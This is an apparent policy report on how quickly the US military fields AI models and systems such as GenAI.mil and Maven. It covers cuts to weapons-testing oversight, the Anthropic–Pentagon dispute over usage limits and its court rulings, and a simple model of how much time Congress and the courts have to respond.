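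The time from decision to delivery is a better test of DoD's own speed. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the service on 9 February, and users got it 203 days later. Grok, which Hegseth announced in January, took more than seven months. Both companies had held contracts since 2025 and the platform was already running, so contracting cannot explain most of the delay. Security approval and technical integration are more likely causes, though the companies may also have needed time to prepare special versions. GenAI.mil handles sensitive unclassified information, and the military ChatGPT has to keep that data inside its own environment and out of OpenAI's training.

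Once a model family is on the platform, newer versions should arrive faster because the connection, the contract and much of the security work already exist. The lag can therefore be seven months for a family's first model but only weeks for an update. Staff could also receive a far more capable model under an approval that officials gave to a weaker one.

### The 30-day target

In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be available for deployment "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

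Hegseth ordered a schedule that would enable the newest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported this as a requirement, which is slightly stronger than his wording, and he did not say what would happen if a model arrived late. The target is still far more ambitious than the one-year limit for a first release on the software pathway.

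If a company released a better model every 90 days and each took 203 days to reach the military, as ChatGPT did after its announcement, two newer models would already be on sale when each one arrived. If each took 30 days, military users would have the newest model for two months out of every three. The 203 days was the time taken to add a service, so it does not show that DoD misses its target for updates. Checking that fairly would require the dates when each version was released to the public and when it reached the military.

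The memo also covers much more than chatbots. Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who reports progress every month, and wanted users to demonstrate early results within six months. One is GenAI.mil, and another, Agent Network, is developing AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years". An office that refuses to share data with the Chief Digital and AI Office must explain why within seven days. This rule could matter as much as newer models, because software needs access to records to find a person or a missile launcher in them.

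Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means roughly that AI systems may not do what their users intend. Abou-Elias and Hartung object in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that he measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. This criticism is not quite fair, because the memo also calls for measures of how AI affects military missions. However, Hegseth set a deadline for deploying models but no minimum standard of accuracy. An office that had to choose between meeting the deadline and testing for another month would know that its leaders were tracking the deadline.

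In June 2026 Trump extended the policy beyond DoD. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days, which ended this autumn, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly add models from several companies and close the gap between the models they use and those available to the public.

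### Government access before the public

The government may now get some models before the public does. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary system for giving the government early access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The system applies to "covered frontier models", which agencies identify through classified tests of how well a model can carry out or assist with cyber operations. The law firm Linklaters explains that the National Security Agency, DoD's signals intelligence agency, had 60 days to develop the tests, and that the framework was due by 1 August.

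A participating company gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. If trusted partners get the model two weeks before everyone else, the government could have it as much as six weeks before the public. Another law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, notes that the order disclaims any power to require a license.

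Early access lets a few specialists test a model's hacking skills, but it does not make the model available across the armed forces. However, the National Security Agency also spies on foreign networks, and a model good enough at hacking to qualify for early access could be useful in that work. If the agency were allowed to use a model operationally during the early period, it would have the model before the public did, reversing the usual lag. Courts and legislators would have had no time to respond to a capability that the public did not yet know existed.

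### Models on classified networks

GenAI.mil is still limited to unclassified work, so its models cannot be used to plan a secret raid. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a company cannot just give users there a link to its ordinary cloud service. Hegseth wants GenAI.mil to eventually cover every classification level.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on classified networks. In November 2024, Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, announced a partnership to offer them Anthropic's Claude through its software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites reports that Claude has since helped US forces in the war with Iran and in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Its exact role in the capture is unclear.

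Replacing Claude was hard. After a dispute over limits on its use, Trump in February 2026 gave federal agencies about six months to stop using it. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that by 20 March a Marine colonel was saying his service would not use it in Maven. But Michael admitted that DoD had relied on a single supplier and that he could not easily "just turn on a few other models". He said that connecting to classified systems takes a lot of work.

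SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. Google refused to renew its Maven contract in 2018, so its return shows how much the industry's attitude has changed. CSIS could not tell which of the new models, if any, would run in Maven. Once DoD has connected several models, it should be able to switch between them much faster. It would then depend less on any one company, and a company that objected to how the military used its model would be less able to interrupt that use.

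### Maven, from photographs to strikes

Project Maven shows how long a military AI system can take to mature and how quickly a new model can be added once it has. DoD began the project in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's main product today is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds.

The system collects pictures, radar data, intercepted signals and reports and shows them on one map. In 2024 the US command in the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. A person checks the label. The system then lists aircraft or weapons that could strike, comparing their distance, fuel and time to reach the target. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

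Staff used to do this by copying information between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, says they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If he is roughly right, most of the time saved came from connecting databases rather than from AI.

Large language models were a late addition to Maven. In November 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven's image analysis, was still only looking to experiment with them, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A year later Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership, and in the first half of 2026 Claude was supporting combat operations through Maven. This took less than three years, compared with nine for Maven itself. Maven already had users, data and permission to run on classified networks, so DoD could add a language model without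 starting a new program. Analysts can now question the system in ordinary language and ask it to find patterns across thousands of detections.

The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users ten months before Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered in March 2026 that it become a program of record. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. DoD has asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system.

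### Where the targeting figures come from

Maven reportedly raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 once Claude was added. Steckler attributes these numbers to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CSIS traces the same tenfold and fivefold increases to an anonymous official in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The figures match exactly, so both accounts almost certainly rest on one person's statement. The official may well know the system but also worked for an agency responsible for part of it.

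The official's figures count targets processed, and far fewer are struck. US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, which is about 7 percent of 5,000. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and commanders' approval, so listing targets faster does not necessarily lead to more attacks.

The first 24 hours came closer to the claimed rate, with about 1,000 strikes. CSIS presents this as ten times what was possible before Maven. But planners can prepare targets for weeks before a war, so the first-day total is weak evidence of how many they can find in a day. Manson herself told Tech Policy Press that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

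None of these figures measures accuracy. If 5 percent of processed targets were mistakes, such as a school bus labeled as a troop carrier, staff would have to catch five mistakes a day when processing 100 targets and 250 when processing 5,000. To keep the number at five with 5,000 targets, the error rate would have to fall to 0.1 percent.

Staff may also have less time to catch errors. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If 20 people had to check 5,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, each would have less than three minutes per target. No source reports that a real unit has worked at that pace, but the calculation shows why claims about targeting speed should be accompanied by an explanation of how the targets are reviewed.

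People also tend to trust a machine's answer too readily when they are busy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that this is more likely when software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They add that developers and the military may not have tested commercial models enough for such work. Most of the technical failures they list come from experiments, so they justify testing Maven carefully but don't show that it has chosen wrong targets.

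The figures also don't show whether the strikes achieved their purpose. Steckler argues that the bombing of Iran has produced few favorable results despite its scale, and compares it with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of success. For coercion, though, accuracy and strategic success may matter less than the number of people required, because a government that needs 20 loyal officers for work that once took 2,000 depends on far fewer people who might refuse.

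Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the Google protests of 2018, according to Lawfare. Inspectors inside the government have better access. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (September 2024) said the office would assess how effectively the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. Inspectors with access to the records could compare a sample of the system's labels with what was on the ground, which would be far more informative than another estimate of targets per day.

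## What has happened to testing, oversight and limits on use

Outsiders cannot easily measure how accurate Maven is, so they depend on testers, auditors and lawyers inside the government. Some check whether a system works, and might find, for example, that the imaginary Air Force drone mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers. Others decide how the military may use a working system, such as whether it may fly the drone over a demonstration in Chicago. Good testing would not protect the demonstrators, and might make the drone better at following them.

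DoD cut its testing staff in 2025, partly to save time. Its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use AI had much less to do with speed.

### Fewer people to oversee testing

The armed services test their own weapons, and a service that has spent ten years on an aircraft has reason to play down the aircraft's faults. In 1983, after several embarrassing failures and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, Congress created the independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The office oversees the testing of weapons on its list and must by law report the results every year. It cannot cancel a weapon, but its reports can show Congress and commanders what a service has left out.

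In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*, he wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that was slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year.

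The office lost fewer people than those numbers suggest, because many of the posts were empty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the office had 82 civilians when Hegseth signed the order. By September 2025 it had recovered to 45 positions, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). If all 45 were civilians, the office lost a little under half its civilian staff, not three-quarters.

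The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the programs removed had finished testing, merged with other programs or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. It now has about 3.8 programs for each position, up from about 3.2 before the staff cuts.

That average understates the change because testers have different expertise. The staff who assess individual weapons told auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their own fields, or both. They said expertise was particularly lacking in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The imaginary drone is supposed to keep working when an enemy jams its link, so a tester who knew little about jamming could miss its most important fault. The office also closed its emerging technologies group,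 though it opened new groups for cyber and space.

Hegseth's order also removed the office's senior civilian deputies, who were roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. GAO found that their standing had affected how relevant the services considered the office, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). Junior testers may find it harder to tell a general that a program has failed.

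Independent oversight is most limited in the middle tier of acquisition. In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon's independent testing office received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Middle-tier programs fall outside the office's formal mandate, and its staff worry that a military service could choose this route to avoid tests the law requires for other programs. Many middle-tier programs begin with immature technology, so they probably need independent testing more than most. GAO has asked Congress to consider explicitly requiring it.

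GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one. This is much weaker evidence of harm than a combat failure would be, but such faults can take years to appear, and DoD now has fewer people looking for them. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who led the testing office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires.

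There is also little evidence that the cuts will save much time. The services still have to run their tests, and in the CSIS comparison of six decades of reform, programs that began under looser central control took longer than the others.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

DoD's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (current version January 2023), covers both reliability and human control. It sets up a review process for these weapons and requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. DoD has never clearly defined that phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

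The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. DoD rewrote it in 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24 and adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to help them. But Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons.

Officials also have to decide which weapons count as autonomous, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. A drone would be only partly autonomous if it used terminal guidance to reach a launcher that its crew had chosen, but fully autonomous if it chose the launcher itself. The aircraft and its software could be the same in both cases except for one setting.

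In June 2026, Trump ordered DoD to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The order was part of the memorandum that told agencies to adopt the most advanced models without delay. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger a rapid revision posed to American and allied forces. He asked how DoD would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

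It is unclear whether DoD has finished the update. The update could strengthen the directive, for example by defining human judgment, or weaken it, and DoD does not need Congress's consent for either. Even a strict version would not cover most surveillance software, because the directive applies only to weapons.

### What the law allows at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, the main legal limit on using soldiers against the public, makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops to put down a rebellion or to enforce federal law where ordinary methods are no longer practicable. Courts have traditionally left it largely to the president to decide whether those conditions exist.

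Courts can still rule on what the troops do, though usually afterward. In September 2025, about twelve weeks after troops arrived in Los Angeles, a federal judge found that the administration had broken the 1878 Posse Comitatus Act by using them for law enforcement there. The government appealed.

Both laws limit soldiers more clearly than they limit software. For example, an analyst can search records for the organizers of a protest without arresting anyone or leaving the office. The Constitution and several surveillance laws restrict wiretaps and searches, but much information about people is public or for sale, and officials can often collect it without a warrant. An official could always read one person's public posts, but AI could let that official read everyone's, match them to purchased location records and list the people who attended a meeting, without taking any step that clearly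 breaks the law.

### Anthropic's two limits

If a contract lets DoD use an AI model for any lawful purpose, these laws are the main outside limit on surveillance. Anthropic thought the laws did not limit surveillance enough.

Since March 2025, DoD has had a version of Claude made for national security work. Anthropic allowed its users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. DoD did not treat those terms as a security risk at the time, and it granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18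 months of vetting.

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when DoD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. DoD asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered DoD to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that lawmakers did not foresee. A better model might one day resolve the reliability objection, but it would make the surveillance problem worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that DoD makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

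DoD held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to fight, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for DoD, objected that Anthropic's terms would restrict the department more than the law does. He also said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told DoD to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit.

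A second episode made him doubt whether Claude would keep working in a crisis. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told DoD that the company did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

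DoD had good reason to reject an arrangement that would make a commander under missile attack wait for a supplier to answer the phone. But Michael gave his account of the meeting in a statement for the later lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. The surveillance limit would also seldom matter during a battle.

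### The government's response

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If he refused, DoD would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop working with it. Alternatively, DoD might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions. The act lets the government require companies to supply what national defense needs.

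Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave DoD and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, including non-defense work. Both men also attacked the company's politics.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and DoD's offices had 180 days to remove the company's products. But on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defense, and news reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

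Other suppliers accepted DoD's approach. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised its concerns, and under his January order their contracts should allow any lawful use. OpenAI announced an agreement with DoD as the break with Anthropic became public. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the "safety layer" in the agreement was "safety theater". Lin did not decide whether he was right.

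A technical safeguard can block a request automatically, which Anthropic's contract could not do. But if a supplier's contract permits every lawful use, blocking a lawful request might breach it. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

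### The two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned cases under one of the procurement laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her in March and ruled against them in August. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, saying it would not lightly override DoD's judgment during a war, and in September it ruled for the government.

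| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The bans by Trump and Hegseth, and the designation under a law from 2010 | The exclusion under a law from 2018 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | DoD acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions |
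| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | Urgency allowed DoD to offer one afterwards |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For DoD, by two votes to one |

The courts disagreed about supply chain risk partly because they were applying different laws. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile because both courts were considering much the same conduct, though Lin was also judging much broader bans.

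The courts also emphasized different technical facts. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once DoD has installed it, and that DoD and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The appeals judges replied that DoD cannot keep using an old version forever, and that Anthropic shapes the behavior of each new one through training. Both points are correct, but every AI company trains its own models, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The main difference between Anthropic and other AI companies was that Anthropic had insisted on conditions and DoD no longer trusted it.

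The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends DoD's concern, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or restrict an important technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought Congress meant to cover deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

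The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, so DoD can keep Claude out of its systems. Lin's ruling blocks the broader bans, but DoD can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

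Anthropic's limits were a weak check even before the dispute, because the company could not tell whether DoD obeyed them. They could still have made abuse harder to organize, because a military lawyer who noticed it could have pointed to a signed contract. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, other suppliers will have a strong reason not to ask for such terms. DoD's argument that companies should not set the limits on lawful uses is reasonable, but it leaves more of those limits for Congress to set.

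### What Congress gets to know

Lawmakers can restrict a use of AI only if they learn of it, and some recent information has reached them late or incomplete. Congress gave the testing office 60 days from the passage of the fiscal 2026 spending law to report how its reorganization had affected testing, but the report had not arrived by May 2026. When Hegseth notified congressional committees that he had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, his letters did not describe the milder measures DoD had considered. Either omission might be minor on its own, but Congress had already struggled to get details of Replicator.

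Civilians inside DoD have had similar trouble overseeing special operations forces. Civilian secretaries hold the legal authority to buy weapons for the Army, Navy and Air Force, but in Special Operations Command the commander, a serving officer, holds it. Congress strengthened an assistant secretary's role in 2016 so that a civilian would oversee the command's purchases, but GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) found in June that the assistant secretary's office could not do so effectively.

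The office had too few people, and it disagreed with the command about which meetings it was entitled to attend and which program information it could see. Thirteen people have held the assistant secretary's job since 2017, or about one every nine months. GAO also examined nine of the command's costliest programs. Most were late, and eight lacked current cost estimates in the online system officials use to monitor them. DoD accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, including one to settle the office's access to meetings and information.

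This matters more now that the command oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The nine programs GAO reviewed were mostly aircraft and small submarines, so they are only a rough guide to how the group will buy drones. DoD will also have to arrange civilian oversight of the new Autonomous Warfare Command, whose planners now have near-term deadlines (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

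### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress is still working on the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which could turn some DoD policies into law. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require DoD to design autonomous weapons so that people can supervise them, stop them and take manual control. It would also write the existing review process into law, so that no defense secretary could abolish it alone.

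DoD would have to keep records of the data and logic a weapon used to select its targets. Investigators could use these records to find out whether a person or the software had made a mistake, but the records could not stop a strike. A separate database would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which might let one unit learn about a problem with another unit's drone before its own drone had the same problem.

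The committee's text largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Another Democrat, Mark Kelly, contributed a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The draft would forbid AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not forbid AI to help choose nuclear targets. But the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges DoD to "maximize uses" of military AI.

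The draft relies heavily on the testing office, which would have to make sure these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy that adapts. But DoD has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Unless Congress refuses the cut or provides more staff, the new duty could become a formality.

The House committee's shorter version would require DoD to update its own directive after considering many of the same issues, which would leave most of the decisions to the department. The Senate version would limit weapons more strongly than surveillance. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills, so older laws would still mainly determine when officials could use AI to search Americans' records.

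## How faster fielding changes the time left to respond

Rules for autonomous weapons will do the most good if they take effect before the military has many such weapons. Faster fielding makes that harder, but how much harder depends on the system. A simple sum with rounded numbers illustrates why, though it is not a forecast.

Let L be the fielding lag, V the time until outsiders learn of a capability, and R the time they then need to act, all in months. L and V both start when the capability becomes technically available. The margin is

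L − (V + R)

The margin is the time between when courts or legislators finish acting and when the capability is in wide use. If a tool takes 40 months to spread, and legislators hear of it after 10 months and need 20 more to pass a law, the margin is 10 months. If the margin is negative, they finish after the capability is already in wide use.

### How long Congress and the courts took over phone records

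Soon after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Medine (2014) told Congress in *Statement of David Medine, Chairman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the program ran on presidential orders until May 2006, when a secret surveillance court approved it. The public learned of it on June 5, 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked.

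| Step | Date | Months since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight board finds no adequate legal basis | 23 January 2014 | Almost 8 |
| Appeals court rules the program unlawful | 7 May 2015 | 23 |
| Congress passes the USA FREEDOM Act | 2 June 2015 | 24 |
| The act's limits take effect | 29 November 2015 | Almost 30 |

The appeals court overturned a Manhattan judge's December 2013 decision, according to ASIL, a society of international lawyers. Congress acted less than a month later, probably more because of a deadline than because of the ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* noted that the provision behind the program was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so members already had to decide what to do with it. Without an expiry date, they might have taken much longer.

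Even then, the new limits did not take effect until 180 days after the act became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA FREEDOM Act Reinstates Expired USA PATRIOT Act Provisions*. Opponents asked the appeals court to halt the program in the meantime, but the court declined because Congress had authorized the collection to continue during the transition, Lawfare reported. R was therefore about 30 months from disclosure to effective limits.

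### The same saving for three systems

Suppose outsiders learn of a capability after six months and need another 30 to act, so V + R is 36 months. For a major weapon, we can use GAO's average of 132 months to first use as L. For a new version of an AI model that DoD already has on its networks, L might be one month, the target Hegseth set in January. For the imaginary Air Force drone, L is about 52 months, measured from its successful flight to the first squadron.

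Suppose a reform saves 15 months on contracting. That is a generous assumption, since even the slowest award in GAO's sample of other transactions took about 16 months.

| System | L | Margin before reform | Margin after reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major weapon | 132 | +96 | +81 |
| Imaginary drone | 52 | +16 | +1 |
| Model update | 1 | −35 | −36 at worst |

The major weapon still has a margin of almost seven years after a 15-month cut in its development time. Even if DoD cut that time in half, to 66 months, the margin would be 30 months. The model update has a negative margin before any reform, and reform can hardly lower it further because the update takes only one month.

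Reform matters most for the drone, because a 15-month saving uses up nearly all of its margin. If a portfolio acquisition executive removed the whole 25-month wait for production money, L would fall to 27 months and the margin to −9 months. On these assumptions, faster buying changes the outcome mainly for systems that now take three to five years to field, including many cheap drones and the programs that keep to the middle tier's five-year limit.

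A reform may also save less time than it seems to. When each step waits for the one before, cutting one step shortens L by no more than the length of that step. When steps overlap, the saving can be smaller. If contracting takes 18 months while engineers spend 13 months on a design, cutting contracting to three months saves only five months, because the design still takes 13.

Holding V and R equal makes the systems easier to compare but is unrealistic. Congress usually hears about a major weapon when DoD first asks for money, years before any unit has it. DoD may never announce a model update. The real gap between the two margins is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

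### What secrecy does to a long margin

The phone records program ran for about 138 months before the public heard of it. If a major weapon stayed secret for that long, its margin would be 132 − (138 + 30), or −36 months. The weapon would have been in service for six months before outsiders knew about it, and for three years before their response took effect.

V should run until someone with both the power and a reason to object learns of a capability. The surveillance court, for example, knew about the phone records program from 2006 and renewed its approval roughly every 90 days. According to Medine, no judge published or even wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 2013, after the leak. His board proposed letting the court hear from a special advocate in suitable cases, so that the judges would not depend on the government's arguments alone.

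Military AI may be especially hard for outsiders to find out about. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that DoD keeps its inventories of AI systems secret and often withholds even basic facts from Congress and the public, such as which kinds of systems it is adopting and how well they work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs immigration enforcement, publishes a list of its AI uses, but the list can come out long after agents start using a tool.

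### When a court can act in days

Judges can move much faster than they did over phone records if someone shows them immediate harm. In October 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked President Trump from deploying the Illinois National Guard. On 16 October an appeals court let him take command of the troops but not deploy them, according to the ILRC, an immigration legal center. On 23 December the Supreme Court left the block in place because the government had not identified any legal authority for taking command. This took less than three months, and the deployment was on hold for most of that time.

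Emergency court orders are less useful against surveillance because a person whose face a computer has matched to a government record may never find out, whereas people in Chicago knew that the president wanted to send troops. If the public takes six months to learn of the one-month model update (V = six months), the margin is negative even if a judge rules on the day the case arrives. If the public learns of the update at once and a judge blocks it within ten days, the margin is about 20 days.

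Court orders issued quickly can also be short-lived. Another Chicago judge restricted the force that immigration agents could use, but an appeals court suspended the injunction and then threw it out in March 2026, after the plaintiffs' case had ended. Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026) reports that the majority considered the injunction overbroad.

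The surest way to shorten R is to have a rule in place before anyone needs it. Forethought wants reformers to keep draft laws ready, because a scandal can give them a brief chance to pass one. It cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 1978 after the Senate's Church Committee exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Drafting a law in advance shortens R somewhat, though members of Congress still have to agree on it.

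### New abilities for old equipment

Equipment can gain new capabilities after the military has it, so fielding lag is a poor predictor of what it will be able to do. Suppose the imaginary drone reaches its squadron in early 2032, and a year later the supplier writes software that lets it follow a person instead of looking for a missile launcher. The Air Force could load the software onto every aircraft within a month. Congress would have only weeks to consider the new use, after having had years to consider the drone itself. In the calculation, the update counts as a separate capability with an L of one month.

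Civilian agencies have already given existing systems new uses in this way. Immigration agents now carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the app sends its pictures to matching systems that Customs and Border Protection already used to check travelers at airports and borders. DHS had spent years building these systems, and the app lets agents use them on the street. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and agents have used them while detaining American protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants.

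Local police may soon have a similar option. Kimery (2026), in *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data*, reported in September that the company Vidizmo was offering facial recognition for images exported from Flock's license plate cameras. The pitch doesn't show that any police force has bought the product. But if a city approved cameras to find stolen cars, the software could let police use the same cameras to find people. A council that wanted a say in this would have to require approval for each new use of the cameras, not just for their purchase.

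### Purchases outside the Pentagon

DoD reforms do not govern how police and immigration agencies buy tools, and these agencies can already buy quickly. On 11 April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a $30 million contract for ImmigrationOS, software to help choose whom to arrest and to track who leaves the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025) reports that ICE held no competition, citing an "urgent and compelling need". The software was due by 25 September, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). ICE renewed the contract on that date, and *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (Jamison, 2025) cites an October notice that described ICE's deportation branch as already using the system.

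ICE went from contract to use in about six months, and it had the software before Hegseth announced his acquisition reforms on 7 November. The press was reporting the contract by 1 May, so the delay in finding out was short. Counting from the contract, with L at six months, V at one and R at 30, the margin would still be −25 months.

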